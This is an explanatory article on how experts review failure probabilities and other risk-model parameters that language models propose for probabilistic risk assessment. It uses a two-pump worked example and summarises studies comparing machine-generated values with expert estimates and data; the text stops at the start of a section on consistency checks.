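# Human review of AI-generated parameters in safety risk models

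## Risk-model parameters and why language models now propose them

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely a complex installation, such as a nuclear power plant, is to have a serious accident. Such accidents are too rare to count and average, so analysts break an accident down into smaller failures, such as a pump that does not start or an operator who misses a step, give each one a probability, and combine these into a probability for the whole accident. The input numbers are the model's parameters, which engineers have long taken from records and from experts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now propose parameters too, and a qualified person then has to decide whether to accept them.

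The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed its first probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) in the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary below comes from the nuclear field. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), a PRA identifies what can go wrong and estimates how often it would happen and what the consequences would be.

### The methods

An analyst uses an event tree to trace what could happen after an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe. The analyst asks whether each protective system in turn works or fails, and every path through the answers ends in a safe state or a bad one. NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) illustrates this with a parachute jump. The initiating event is the jump from the aeroplane. The tree branches on whether the main parachute opens and whether the reserve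 opens, and only the path on which both fail ends in a casualty.

A fault tree works backward from one failure to its causes. "Reserve chute fails" is at the top, and the causes below it are a tangled chute, a broken rip cord, and a dead battery. Logic gates join the causes, with an AND gate where all of them must occur and an OR gate where any one is enough. A nuclear PRA uses both kinds of tree. Analysts draw a fault tree for each system in the event tree, estimate the frequency of every sequence that ends in core damage, and add these frequencies up, as the NRC describes.

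In human reliability analysis, analysts identify the actions that plant staff might omit or get wrong and estimate a human error probability (HEP) for each. An HEP is the probability that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Time pressure, poor displays or inadequate training can multiply an HEP several times over, and the methods treat such conditions as performance influencing factors (also called performance shaping factors).

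A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is closer to a table. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail (a valve may fail to open, fail to close, or open when it should not) and works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. According to the NRC, analysts generally use an FMEA in nuclear PRAs only to find initiating events for new designs with no operating history. In other industries, analysts commonly score every failure mode for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and those scores are parameters too.

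Finally, a Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. An arrow from "operator tired" to "display misread" means that the probability of a misreading depends on whether the operator is tired. Each quantity has a table of conditional probabilities, with an entry for every combination of the conditions that feed into it, so the tables grow fast. A yes-or-no event with five yes-or-no conditions needs 32 probabilities. Few of those combinations will have occurred often enough for anyone to estimate the probability by counting cases.

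### Structure, parameters and two pumps

A risk model's structure is the set of events it contains and how they combine. Its parameters are the numbers attached to those events, each with its uncertainty. An error in either can make the result wrong, even if the other is correct. For example, a fault tree can give a bad answer because it omits a cause or because it uses a bad human error probability (HEP).

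A small example makes the difference concrete. A plant has a main cooling pump and a backup. It loses cooling if the main pump fails, with probability 0.01, and the backup is unavailable. The backup is unavailable if it fails to start, with probability 0.005, or if the operator fails to start it, with probability *h*. That is the whole structure: an OR gate for the backup, under an AND gate for the loss of cooling. If the failures are independent, then

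P(cooling lost) = 0.01 × [1 − (1 − 0.005)(1 − *h*)] = 0.01 × (0.005 + *h* − 0.005*h*).

The result is about 6.0 in 100,000 with *h* = 0.001 and about 15 in 100,000 with *h* = 0.01, so a tenfold error in *h* changes the result by a factor of 2.5. The change is less than tenfold because the backup's own fault contributes 5 in 100,000 whatever the value of *h*. This fixed contribution reduces the effect of an error much more when *h* is small. Between *h* = 0.0001 and *h* = 0.001, the result rises only from 5.1 to 6.0 in 100,000, but at *h* = 0.1 it exceeds 100 in 100,000. The harm done by a wrong parameter therefore depends on the structure of the model and on the parameter's true value.

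Analysts use importance measures to help decide which inputs deserve attention. One of these, the Fussell-Vesely importance, is the fraction of the total risk that would vanish if the probability of a given event were zero. For the operator's error, it is about 17 per cent when *h* is 0.001 and about 67 per cent when *h* is 0.01. If the true value is 0.01 and somebody enters 0.001, the model understates the risk and also ranks the operator's error as a minor contributor, which gives analysts less reason to check the value.

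The result also depends on the assumption that the pump failures and the operator's error are independent. But a loss of electrical power could disable both pumps at once, and an alarm flood from the first failure could make the operator's error more likely. According to the NRC, analysts give such shared causes special scrutiny when they build fault trees.

### Where the numbers come from

The obvious source for the pumps is operating data. Five failures in 1,000 attempted starts give an estimated failure probability of 0.005. The NRC reserves this simple ratio for cases with enough events to make it reliable. In other cases, analysts use Bayesian methods, starting with a prior estimate and updating it with whatever local evidence exists. The prior often comes from a generic database, which pools records of similar components at many plants. Pooling provides more failures to count, but the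 average pump in the database may differ from the modeled pump in age, maintenance or duty.

Human errors are harder to count. Suppose that crews have started the backup pump 300 times without a mistake. If the true HEP were 0.01, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of this record, so 300 successes are barely enough to reject 0.01 and far too few to establish 0.001. Few plants will have had 300 real emergencies in which an operator had to start a backup pump.

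Simulators fill part of the gap. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute keeps a database of how operating crews performed in full-scope simulators of the APR1400 reactor design, and has used it to build a method called EMBRACE. *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) describes how the method works. The analyst splits a procedure into primitive tasks of 22 types, each with a nominal error probability, such as 0.00011 for reading a simple value and 0.00184 for operating a simple on/off control. The analyst then multiplies these probabilities by weights for the conditions, adds the results, and reduces the sum to allow for colleagues who catch the error.

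In the two-pump example, if starting the backup is one simple on/off action, the nominal value of *h* is about 0.0018. High stress has a weight of 5 for such an action, which raises *h* to 0.0092 before any credit for recovery. One judgement about stress thus accounts for most of the difference between the example's two values of *h*, even though the method's base rates come from observation.

EMBRACE has a separate term for running out of time, which the analyst adds to the first. Its value is 1 − Φ[ln(*T*a/*T*r)/0.3403], where *T*a is the time available, *T*r the time the crew requires and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The term is about 0.0006 when the crew has three times as much time as it needs, and about 0.02 when it has twice as much. An analyst who misjudges how long the crew takes can therefore get this term wrong by a factor of more than thirty, and the simulator's error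 counts would not reveal the mistake.

When neither records nor simulators can supply a parameter, analysts turn to experts. The NRC distinguishes expert judgment, which may be just one specialist's opinion, from expert elicitation, a formal, documented process in which several experts give their judgments and an analyst combines them. Elicitation is used mainly to express uncertainty, and it typically produces a probability distribution.

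Every parameter should come with a distribution, whatever its source, because a single figure doesn't show how little evidence may support it. For small probabilities, analysts usually use a lognormal distribution and state its width as an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. In EMBRACE, the error factor is 10 for HEPs below 0.001, 7 from 0.001 to 0.006, and 4 between 0.01 and 0.03. If 0.001 is the median for *h*, the factor of 7 gives a 90 per cent range from 0.00014 to 0.007, and the uncertainty in *h* alone makes the probability of losing cooling range from about 5.1 to about 12 in 100,000. Analysts usually carry such ranges through a large model by Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from every distribution and recalculating the result.

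However, the range does not protect against a wrong central value. If an analyst enters 0.001 when the true value is 0.01, the interval stops at 0.007 and excludes the true value. The rule sets the interval's width by the size of the number entered, so the interval looks reasonable whether or not the number is right.

### Why language models look attractive

Building risk models and estimating their parameters is slow. Even the most basic PRA model takes a lot of effort, according to the NRC, and a formal elicitation requires several specialists to prepare, meet and write down their reasons. Available data replace little of this work. In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list scarce high-quality data and continued reliance on expert judgment among the obstacles to controlling human error. Kim and colleagues are more critical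 of older human reliability methods, arguing that they rely on subjective judgments and outdated data from analogue control rooms.

A language model seems to address both difficulties. Given a procedure, an incident report or a task description, it can return a probability with a written justification in seconds, and it can do this for all 32 cells of a conditional probability table. The probabilities may be inaccurate, however, and they are hard to check because language models are used for parameters that have little observed data.

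Early proposals to use language models in PRA, from 2023 and 2024, concerned analysis, structure and paperwork more than parameters. Ball (2023), in *Enhancing Nuclear PRA with Large Language Models*, proposed putting a language model inside SAPHIRE, NRC's PRA software, arguing that the time and expertise a PRA requires limit its usefulness. Users would describe what they wanted in ordinary language, and the language model would write the commands, run the analysis and draft the report. Ball planned to compare its conclusions with expert evaluations. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework*, came somewhat closer to parameters. They trained BERT, an early type of language model, to assign one of four types to events that begin while a reactor is shut down, a task for which large labelled datasets do not exist. Counts of such events are used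 to estimate initiating-event frequencies.

In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, an early paper from the French utility EDF, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024) asked Microsoft Copilot for a fault tree of a system that needs two of its three components to work. Such a system fails when any two components fail, so the tree should include three pairs: A and B, A and C, and B and C. Copilot's first tree included only two. If each component fails with probability 0.01, the omission lowers the system's calculated failure probability from about 3 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000.

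They then gave Copilot the faulty tree to review, along with the system description, and it reported no error. When they added one word to the description, making it read "any two out of three", Copilot found the missing pair. According to a footnote, newer models later got all the examples right at the first attempt, so this mistake has little bearing on current systems. The argument that Rychkov and colleagues drew from it is still relevant. Software can check whether a fault tree is well formed, but as far as they know, only peer review and expert judgment can establish whether it represents the system correctly. They therefore made review by engineers a condition for using AI-written documentation.

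To the user, asking for a failure probability is much like asking for a fault tree, and it is an easy next step, but the output is harder to check. An engineer can find a missing pair in a fault tree by listing the pairs, but has no similar way to tell whether 0.001 or 0.01 is right for the operator in the two-pump plant. Both look like reasonable human error probabilities, and a language model can write a fluent paragraph to support either.

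### From proposal to use

The usual workflow has four steps. First, an analyst describes the task or component to the language model, perhaps with plant documents attached, and the language model proposes a value, often with a range and a rationale. Second, a qualified person reviews the value against the available evidence, such as plant records, a generic database, a simulator study or their own experience of the task. Third, the reviewer accepts, changes or rejects the value, and should record why. Fourth, an accepted value goes into the risk model, where the calculation uses it exactly as it would a measured value.

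Analysts already review suggestions from more conventional software. The program that supports EMBRACE looks up the primitive tasks for each sentence of a procedure in a database, and Kim and colleagues describe the analyst's job as shifting towards reviewing and adjusting the suggestions. Each nominal probability in EMBRACE can be traced to a table of simulator results, but a value from a language model may have no such table behind it, so the reviewer has to supply the grounds for believing it.

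A reviewer may reject a sound value, which wastes time and may make the model less accurate. Over-acceptance, in which the reviewer passes a wrong value that the available evidence could have exposed, is more worrying. The error also affects later decisions, because organisations reuse their risk models. NRC mentions using them to plan inspections, judge how serious an equipment failure is, and control risk while several systems are down for maintenance. If a reviewer has accepted *h* = 0.001 where 0.01 was right, each of these uses starts from 6 in 100,000 instead of 15 in 100,000, with the operator ranked well below the backup pump as a source of risk.

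## How machine-generated values compare with expert estimates and data

How much a review has to catch depends on how often the language model's numbers are wrong, and by how much. Researchers have begun to measure this for machine-generated values, meaning parameters that a language model has proposed and no qualified person has yet accepted. The evidence comes from risk analysis and from Bayesian networks in other fields, so it applies fairly directly to risk parameters, but there is little of it. The tests compare language models with experts or published tables, and none compares a machine-generated human error probability (HEP) with the observed error rate for the same task.

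### Conditional probabilities

The largest comparison is by Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They gave language models the structure of 80 published Bayesian networks and a description of each quantity, then asked for the probabilities. The language models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers tried both asking for a quantity's whole distribution at once and asking for the probability of each state separately. When they asked separately, they divided each answer by the sum of the answers so that the probabilities added up to one.

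That division can hide a problem. Suppose the separate answers are 0.02 for "pump fails" and 0.70 for "pump works". Dividing by their sum, 0.72, turns the 0.02 into 0.028 and produces a valid distribution. A reviewer who sees only the 0.028 cannot tell that the original answers left 28 per cent of the probability unaccounted for.

The language models' tables were closer to the published ones than random or uniform tables were. Nafar and colleagues measured closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

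D = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the reference probability of each state and *q* the proposed one. D is zero when the two distributions match. The measure suits a general comparison, but it is forgiving about rare events. If the true probability of a failure is 0.01 and the language model proposes 0.001, D is only 0.014. Proposing 0.6 for an event whose probability is 0.5 gives a D of 0.020, which is worse, although few risk analysts would lose sleep over it.

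The uniform table is also easy to beat where failures are rare, because it gives a pump a 0.5 probability of failing. If the true value is 0.01, the uniform guess has a D of 0.64, while a proposal of 0.1 (ten times too high) has a D of 0.07. A language model could therefore beat the uniform table by a wide margin and still be wrong by a factor of ten on every small probability. The results neither show that this happened nor rule it out.

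Nafar and colleagues do not propose to use the numbers on their own where data exist. They treat each one as a prior and combine it with observed counts:

*p* = (α*q* + *c*) / (α + *n*),

where *q* is the language model's probability for a state, *c* the number of times the state occurred, *n* the number of observations and α a weight that the analyst chooses. Suppose that *q* is 0.001 and that operators made 5 errors in 500 attempts. With α at 100, the combined estimate is 0.0085, close to the observed 0.01. With α at 1,000 it is 0.004. Across the 80 networks, priors from language models gave better estimates than uniform priors did, and they helped even with large samples. But when *n* is zero the formula returns *q* whatever the value of α, and many of the parameters that analysts would like a language model to supply have an *n* of zero or close to it.

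*Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks* (Kandris, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. The group, at Imperial College London, built a network to model how green roofs, drainage and similar measures affect runoff and temperature in a city, a subject on which data are scattered. They obtained one set of parameters from human experts, another from language models alone, and a third from language models that had to retrieve and cite evidence from a prepared set of documents.

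To keep the number of parameters down, they used Noisy-OR gates. Each cause has its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing the effect, a "leak" probability covers causes outside the network, and the gate combines them:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ),

with the product running over the causes that are present. An event with five possible causes then needs 6 numbers instead of 32.

The machine-generated parameters passed the researchers' coherence tests, which included checks for valid bounds and for whether probabilities rose where they should. They varied little when the researchers repeated the questions, and the resulting networks ranked the test scenarios in a plausible order. But individual parameters differed from the experts' values. Kandris and colleagues describe these differences without giving their size. In some of the scenarios involving climate and ageing infrastructure,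 wrong parameters also distorted results further down the network. The researchers concluded that the values were a workable starting point that needed expert supervision.

Coherent parameters can still be wrong. A Noisy-OR gate guarantees some of the coherence itself, because adding a cause can never lower the probability of the effect. For example, with a leak of 0.01 and two causes with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the effect has a probability of 7.8 per cent when both causes are present. Dividing all three parameters by ten lowers this to 0.8 per cent, yet the bounds are still valid, the probability still rises with each cause, and the second cause is still the stronger. Tests of coherence and ordering therefore catch a parameter that is out of line with its neighbours but miss an error that all the parameters share.

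### Cyber-risk factors

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares estimates from a language model with those from a panel of experts. The paper models how much damage attackers could do with help from increasingly capable AI systems. The parameters included the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year and the damage per successful attack.

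For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller firm, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they made estimates separately, discussed them, and then estimated again. The researchers also simulated a panel by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different expert personas. Each parameter needed a value for each of five levels of AI skill, defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI system could complete. Each expert therefore had to make 50 estimates per round, a workload that makes a simulated panel appealing.

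For probabilities, the simulated panel stayed within 6% of the human experts on average and never differed by more than 15%. Murray and colleagues do not specify whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the experts' value. If the experts estimate 0.40, six percentage points allows anything from 0.34 to 0.46, while 6% of the value allows only 0.376 to 0.424. For a human error probability of 0.01, six percentage points would cover everything from zero to 0.07. Until the units are known, the results show reasonable agreement on mid-range probabilities but cannot support a claim about rare events.

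Agreement was much worse for quantities, such as the number of attackers. The simulated panel's estimates of these were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70 per cent. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its factors, so two factors that are each 70 per cent too low reduce the product to 9 per cent of its correct value. In the full ransomware model, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in risk from AI than the simulated panel's did, in places by more than a factor of ten, which the 6 per cent figure alone would not lead a reader to expect.

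For some parameters, the simulated panel also gave lower risk estimates for harder benchmark tasks. This should not have happened, because the prompt stated that the AI system could complete every task up to and including the one described. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have responded to how relevant the task was to the attack step. They also consider that their ranking of the tasks may be wrong, and that the human experts' estimates may have risen smoothly because the experts saw all the tasks together. The experts also made mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which they had apparently ignored, and another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty.

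### Human error probabilities

For HEPs, the closest thing to a test of accuracy is by Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *KRAIL*. KRAIL is a program that joins a language model to IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's collection of human error data, which includes three tables of base HEPs. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, does not make up a probability. It reads a description of a task and proposes five attributes:

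- the relevant attribute of a performance influencing factor (PIF), such as an unfamiliar scenario
- the kind of mental or physical step that might fail
- the task and the measure of error
- how the source study measured the PIF
- any other PIFs that were present

An expert accepts or corrects these attributes, and the program then uses them to look up an HEP in a database built from the tables.

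Xiao and colleagues tested the attributes, not the HEPs, and counted an answer as correct if the right value was among the language model's top five suggestions. The results below are for prompts with five worked examples.

| Attribute | Scenario familiarity (59 entries collected) | Information availability (11) | Task complexity (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF attribute | 78% | 89% | 72% |
| Step that might fail | 89% | 100% | 100% |
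| Task and error measure | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| PIF measure | 87% | 87% | 68% |
| Other PIFs | 67% | 100% | 94% |

Most of the perfect scores are in the column with only 11 entries. In the scenario familiarity column, at most about two-thirds of the cases can have had all five attributes right, even with five guesses per attribute. Without worked examples, accuracy in that column fell to 63 per cent for the PIF attribute and 37 per cent for other PIFs.

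One wrong attribute can change the HEP enormously, so the 78 per cent figure should not be read as the accuracy of the HEP. Xiao and colleagues reproduce two entries from IDHEAS-DATA for the same error, an operator dismissing critical data while assessing an emergency. The HEP is 0.0016 if the operator has not formed a mistaken expectation and 0.25, about 156 times as high, if the operator has. With these values as *h* in the two-pump example, the probability of losing cooling is 6.6 and 254 in 100,000 respectively. A list of five suggestions could contain both entries and count as correct, but the reviewer would still have to choose between them.

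Xiao and colleagues also drew their test cases from five of the studies behind the IDHEAS-DATA tables, writing them with the help of a language model and experts. The program's database and worked examples came from the same tables. The test therefore shows how well the language model matches a case to an entry that is known to exist. An analyst with a new control-room task may have no such entry, and would need to know whether the language model proposes a similar but misleading one or none at all.

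### FMEA scores

In FMEA, analysts score each failure for severity, occurrence (likelihood) and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the failure is hard to notice. Analysts multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

In November 2023, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 write FMEAs for consumer products such as fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds (*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*). Thirteen product-safety experts made 24 assessments of the results, and rated the lists of failure modes more highly than the numerical scores. For the completeness of the lists, 79 per cent of the ratings were "good" or better. About 54 per cent of the ratings for the severity scores were "poor" or "fair", as were about 70 per cent for likelihood and 65 per cent for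 detection.

These percentages are ratings of quality and don't show the size of the errors. The experts did not score the failure modes themselves beforehand, so nobody can calculate how far ChatGPT's scores of seven were from the scores they would have given. The language model is also long out of date. The contrast within one document is still useful, because the same experts thought fairly well of the list and poorly of the numbers attached to it.

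More recent results look better. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) compared FMEAs that general-purpose language models produced from diagrams of automotive systems with a reference that experts had validated. The models were 92 per cent accurate in extracting signals and categorising components, but again less accurate in the three scores, at 70 to 90 per cent. Poorly drawn diagrams markedly reduced the precision of the output, and the models could not reliably devise new detection measures.

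With 70 to 90 per cent accuracy per score, all three scores needed for the risk priority number would be right only 34 to 73 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. Accuracy also depends on the tolerance, meaning how large an error still counts as correct. A program that always answered 5 would be "within one point" for every failure mode that an expert scored 4, 5 or 6. Before relying on an accuracy figure, a reviewer needs to know the tolerance and how accurate a constant guess would have been.

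### What kinds of numerical error occur

The errors in these studies, and in related work on human reliability, call for different checks.

The most obvious error is a wrong magnitude. One of Collier and colleagues' experts found the scores "too severe and too common", and another thought nearly all the hazards were scored at the high end for likelihood and difficulty of detection. In the ransomware scenario, by contrast, the simulated panel's quantities were well below the experts'. The direction of the error depends on the task, and probably on the language model and the prompt too, so a reviewer can't assume that language models generally exaggerate or understate and correct for that.

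A number can also be reasonable but belong to a different context. A pump's failure probability in clean water, for example, doesn't apply in seawater. In a test of Claude Opus 4.1, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, noted that two pressure setpoints in its reactor scenario might not belong to the same plant design, and their reviewers found terms from different human reliability methods mixed together. Collier and colleagues' experts complained that ChatGPT had treated consumer products as workplace equipment. One pointed out that ChatGPT had given poor drainage, presumably in a dehumidifier, a severity of only 5 because it had considered damage to the appliance but not flooding in the house. Such errors are hard to see from the number alone, so the reviewer has to ask which plant, equipment and conditions it describes.

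False precision is an interval too narrow for the evidence behind it. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical intervals than those in the baseline they had received. Such intervals can distort the mean as well as the stated uncertainty. For quantities, the risk model used a distribution whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest values and *m* is the most likely one. If the most likely number of attacks is 10 and the range is 1 to 100, the mean is 23.5. If a language model keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the mean falls by more than half, to 10.

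In two of the nine cyber models, expected losses fell below the baseline once attackers had current AI tools. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to reasons the language model gave, such as the tools misleading their users, and partly to narrower intervals around the estimates. A reviewer who checked only the central values would have missed the narrower intervals.

A language model may also support a number with an invented source. Cheng, Doberstein and Mosleh (2026), in *LLM-Based Extraction of Causal Relationships among Organizational Factors*, used GPT-5-mini to search 266 publications for evidence of how organisational factors, such as training and leadership, affect one another. The evidence was meant for human reliability models, and they required a direct excerpt for every claim. Some excerpts were weak or incoherent, and there was occasional fabrication, even though the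 model had been given each document. When an analyst asks for an HEP and a reference without supplying any documents, there is no text to constrain the answer. An invented source gives the analyst no reason to believe the number, though the number may still be correct.

In the same work, 96.4 per cent of the 1,538 pieces of evidence that GPT-5-mini returned carried a label from the researchers' list of 38 relationships. Cheng and colleagues warn that this is not an accuracy rate, because nobody had independently checked every excerpt and interpretation. They add that the number of excerpts for a relationship is not a conditional probability. Training appeared as a cause of knowledge and abilities 106 times, which reflects how often authors write about training but does not estimate how much training reduces error.

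Finally, repeated answers from a language model may vary too little. Murray and colleagues' five simulated experts varied less than the nine real ones. They acknowledge that this might be genuine agreement, or that five personas on one language model might be less diverse than separate people. In that case, an analyst who uses the spread between runs as the parameter's uncertainty will enter too narrow a distribution, because that spread measures variation in the model's output rather than how well the failure probability is known.

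### Why agreement and repeatability are not accuracy

A value is accurate if it is close to the actual frequency of the event, so a value that matches the experts' estimates is only as accurate as those estimates. If the true human error probability is 0.01 and both the expert and the language model estimate 0.001, they agree perfectly but are both wrong by a factor of ten. Shared errors are quite likely, because language models learn from handbooks, reports and papers that experts have also read or written.

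Disagreement is equally ambiguous. When the experts' estimate of the increase in ransomware risk is ten times the simulated panel's, either could be nearer the truth. Murray and colleagues note that all their experts might be far from the true value. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that nobody can yet settle the matter because there are few data on harm that can be traced directly to the use of AI. They therefore check language models against human experts. This is defensible, but the comparison can show that the models are accurate only to the extent that the experts are.

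Official data tables may include expert judgement. Several of the IDHEAS-DATA entries that Xiao and colleagues reproduce, including the pair at 0.0016 and 0.25, are marked "Expert judgment". A language model that retrieved one of them correctly would be reporting an expert's estimate that isn't based on a count of errors.

Validating a whole risk model does not solve this problem. Liang, Meng and Mu (2026), in *Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems*, used a specialised language model to help build a Bayesian network and validated their method using recent accidents. Accidents can show whether a network contains the right causes and ranks them sensibly, but they are much weaker evidence about any single parameter, since a value that is too high can compensate for another that is too low. In the two-pump plant, an error in a small *h* barely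 changed the result, and no accident record would reveal it.

Repeatability is easier to mistake for accuracy because it is easy to measure. An analyst can ask the same question a hundred times in an afternoon, and a stable answer is reassuring. For the average of *n* independent runs,

mean squared error = bias² + variance/*n*,

where bias is the distance between the language model's long-run average and the truth. More runs reduce only the variance. Suppose that the answers centre on 0.001 when the truth is 0.01. On a scale of powers of ten the bias is 1, and if the runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean squared error is 1.0025 for a single run and 1.000025 for a hundred. The extra 99 runs have achieved almost nothing. Analysts can also lower a language model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. At zero the answers may be nearly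 identical, and no more accurate than before.

Repeating a question can expose an unreliable value. If one run gives 0.001 and the next gives 0.05, at least one of them is badly wrong. But consistent answers can also be wrong, so repetition can't confirm that a value is accurate.

Language models learn from large amounts of public text, which may include the reference values researchers use to test them. The 80 networks in Nafar and colleagues' test came from a public collection drawn from academic papers. Idaho National Laboratory publishes generic failure data for components, such as pumps that fail to start, and the NRC uses these data in its own plant models. If a language model returns the right value for such a pump, researchers can't tell from the value alone whether the model made a sensible estimate or reproduced a published table.

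When an analyst wants a generic failure probability, a language model that recalls the published value gives the right answer, though looking it up would be safer. But people go wrong when they extend the model's test score to parameters that no table contains. The model might do well on common pumps because their failure rates are published, and badly on a new valve or an unusual operator action, where an analyst needs more help. If a test mixes the two kinds of parameter, its average score does not accurately describe the model's performance on either kind.

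Researchers could reduce the problem by using unpublished plant records or data collected after the language model's training ended, and by reporting separate scores for parameters with and without a public source. This is practical for components that fail often enough for researchers to count the failures. Small human error probabilities (HEPs) are much harder to check, since observing even ten errors at a true rate of 0.001 would take about 10,000 comparable attempts. Researchers could therefore measure how accurate language models are about pumps and valves long before they can do the same for operator errors.

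## How an expert validates a single parameter

Average error rates can help an analyst judge how wary to be of a language model, but a reviewer has to decide about one value at a time, usually with no correct answer to compare it with. Suppose a language model's output for the operator in the two-pump plant is *h* = 0.001, with a 90 per cent range of 0.0005 to 0.002. The accompanying explanation cites simulator data and describes starting a standby pump as a simple, well-practised control-room action.

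The reviewer can check what event the value describes, where it came from, whether the source fits this plant and task, whether its magnitude and uncertainty are reasonable, and whether it is consistent with related values. *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005) set out most of these checks for the NRC as advice on values produced by human analysts. The advice comes from practice in risk analysis, not from experiments on reviewers.

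### What the number describes and where it came from

"Operator fails to start the backup pump" could mean several things. The operator might not notice that the main pump has stopped, might notice but decide to wait, might use the wrong control, or might start the backup too late to help. Under the NRC guidance, the definition should be precise enough to include a deadline. A usable definition for *h* would be "the crew does not start the backup pump from the control room within 25 minutes of the main pump stopping."

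The guidance also requires a human error probability (HEP) to cover both diagnosis and execution, unless the analyst can justify leaving one out. If the 0.001 covers only the use of the control, and the crew has a 0.01 chance of not recognising that the backup is needed, then

*h* = 1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.011.

The 0.001 could therefore be accurate for the control and still be wrong by a factor of eleven as a value of *h*. Equipment failure probabilities need the same check. For example, a pump's probability of failing to start is not a substitute for its probability of stopping after it has started.

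Next, the reviewer needs the exact source, down to the table and row, and the number of errors and attempts if available. "Simulator data" is too vague to check. If this refers to the data behind EMBRACE, the nearest entry is 0.00184, for a simple on/off control, so the proposed 0.001 must include some further adjustment. It may include credit for a colleague who notices the mistake. The reviewer has to check this, because that credit would be counted twice if the risk model already has a separate event for the colleague. If the reviewer can't find a source, the explanation is only an assertion, and the reviewer has to estimate *h* from other evidence or leave it open.

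### Whether the source fits this plant

A real source may describe a different plant. The NRC guidance warns analysts not to take timing from another plant, or from an "average" one, without justification, because equipment, procedures and travel times differ. The alarms that prompt the action may also appear at different times, even in two accidents at the same plant.

Timing matters a great deal in the two-pump plant. Suppose crews at the source plant need 5 minutes to start the backup. With 25 minutes available, EMBRACE's term for running out of time is about one in a million, which the analyst can ignore. At the two-pump plant, however, the procedure has several other steps first, and crews need 11 minutes in a simulator exercise. The time term rises to 0.0079. Adding the 0.0018 for the control gives an *h* of about 0.0097, before any allowance for stress or recovery. The proposed value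 of 0.001 is therefore about ten times too low, which the analyst could not have discovered from the number alone.

The guidance recommends looking for such differences by talking through the procedure with operators or trainers, walking through the task where it happens, and watching crews in a simulator. A single action in the procedure may require a long series of switch operations. Training may also make operators reluctant to restart reactor coolant pumps, even when the procedure calls for it. A language model given only the procedure would not have this information.

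### Magnitude and uncertainty

According to the NRC guidance, most human error probabilities (HEPs) for actions after an initiating event lie between 0.0001 and 0.1. An expert can use this range to question a proposed value of 0.000001, but 0.001 and 0.01 both fall well within it. The guidance also links values to conditions, which is more useful. An HEP of 0.0001 to 0.001 is reasonable if the action is simple and familiar, the procedure and training fit, the cues are clear and the crew has plenty of time. A mix of good and bad conditions suggests about 0.01. If the situation is confusing, crews rarely train for it and only an aggressive crew would finish in time, even 0.5 or 1 may be reasonable.

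Starting the backup is simple, but the crew has only a little more than twice the time it needs. These mixed conditions again favour 0.01. Experience can provide another check, since an HEP of 0.001 or lower is suspect if operators are known to struggle with the action in a simulator. Analyses of similar plants are less helpful, according to the guidance, because their values may differ for good reasons.

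The reviewer can use generic data for the pumps. One NRC report gives averages for about 50 component types and 150 combinations of component and failure mode, based on records from 1998 to 2002. A proposed value that differs tenfold from such an average isn't necessarily wrong, but somebody should be able to explain the difference.

The proposed range for *h* fails more clearly. Its upper end is only four times its lower end, whereas a factor of 10 to 100 or more is typical according to the NRC guidance. Error counts alone would justify such a narrow range only after about six errors, or about 6,000 attempts at an error rate of 0.001. Even then, the range would account only for random variation in the count, not for the possibility that the attempts came from an easier task.

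The reviewer should also ask whether 0.001 is a mean or a median. The guidance calls for means, but an error factor describes the spread around a median. For a lognormal distribution with error factor EF,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(EF)/1.645.

With EMBRACE's error factor of 7, the mean is about twice the median. If the language model's 0.001 is a median and an analyst enters it as a mean, the risk model understates *h* by about half.

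Alternatively, the value may describe only the easy case. Suppose that *h* is 0.001 when the control room is quiet and 0.01 during an alarm flood, and that half of main-pump failures set off a flood. Under the guidance, the analyst would use the weighted average, 0.0055, unless the risk model treats the two cases separately. A language model's estimate based only on a quiet control room would be 0.001, and the explanation given with it might still be sensible.

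### Consistency with related values

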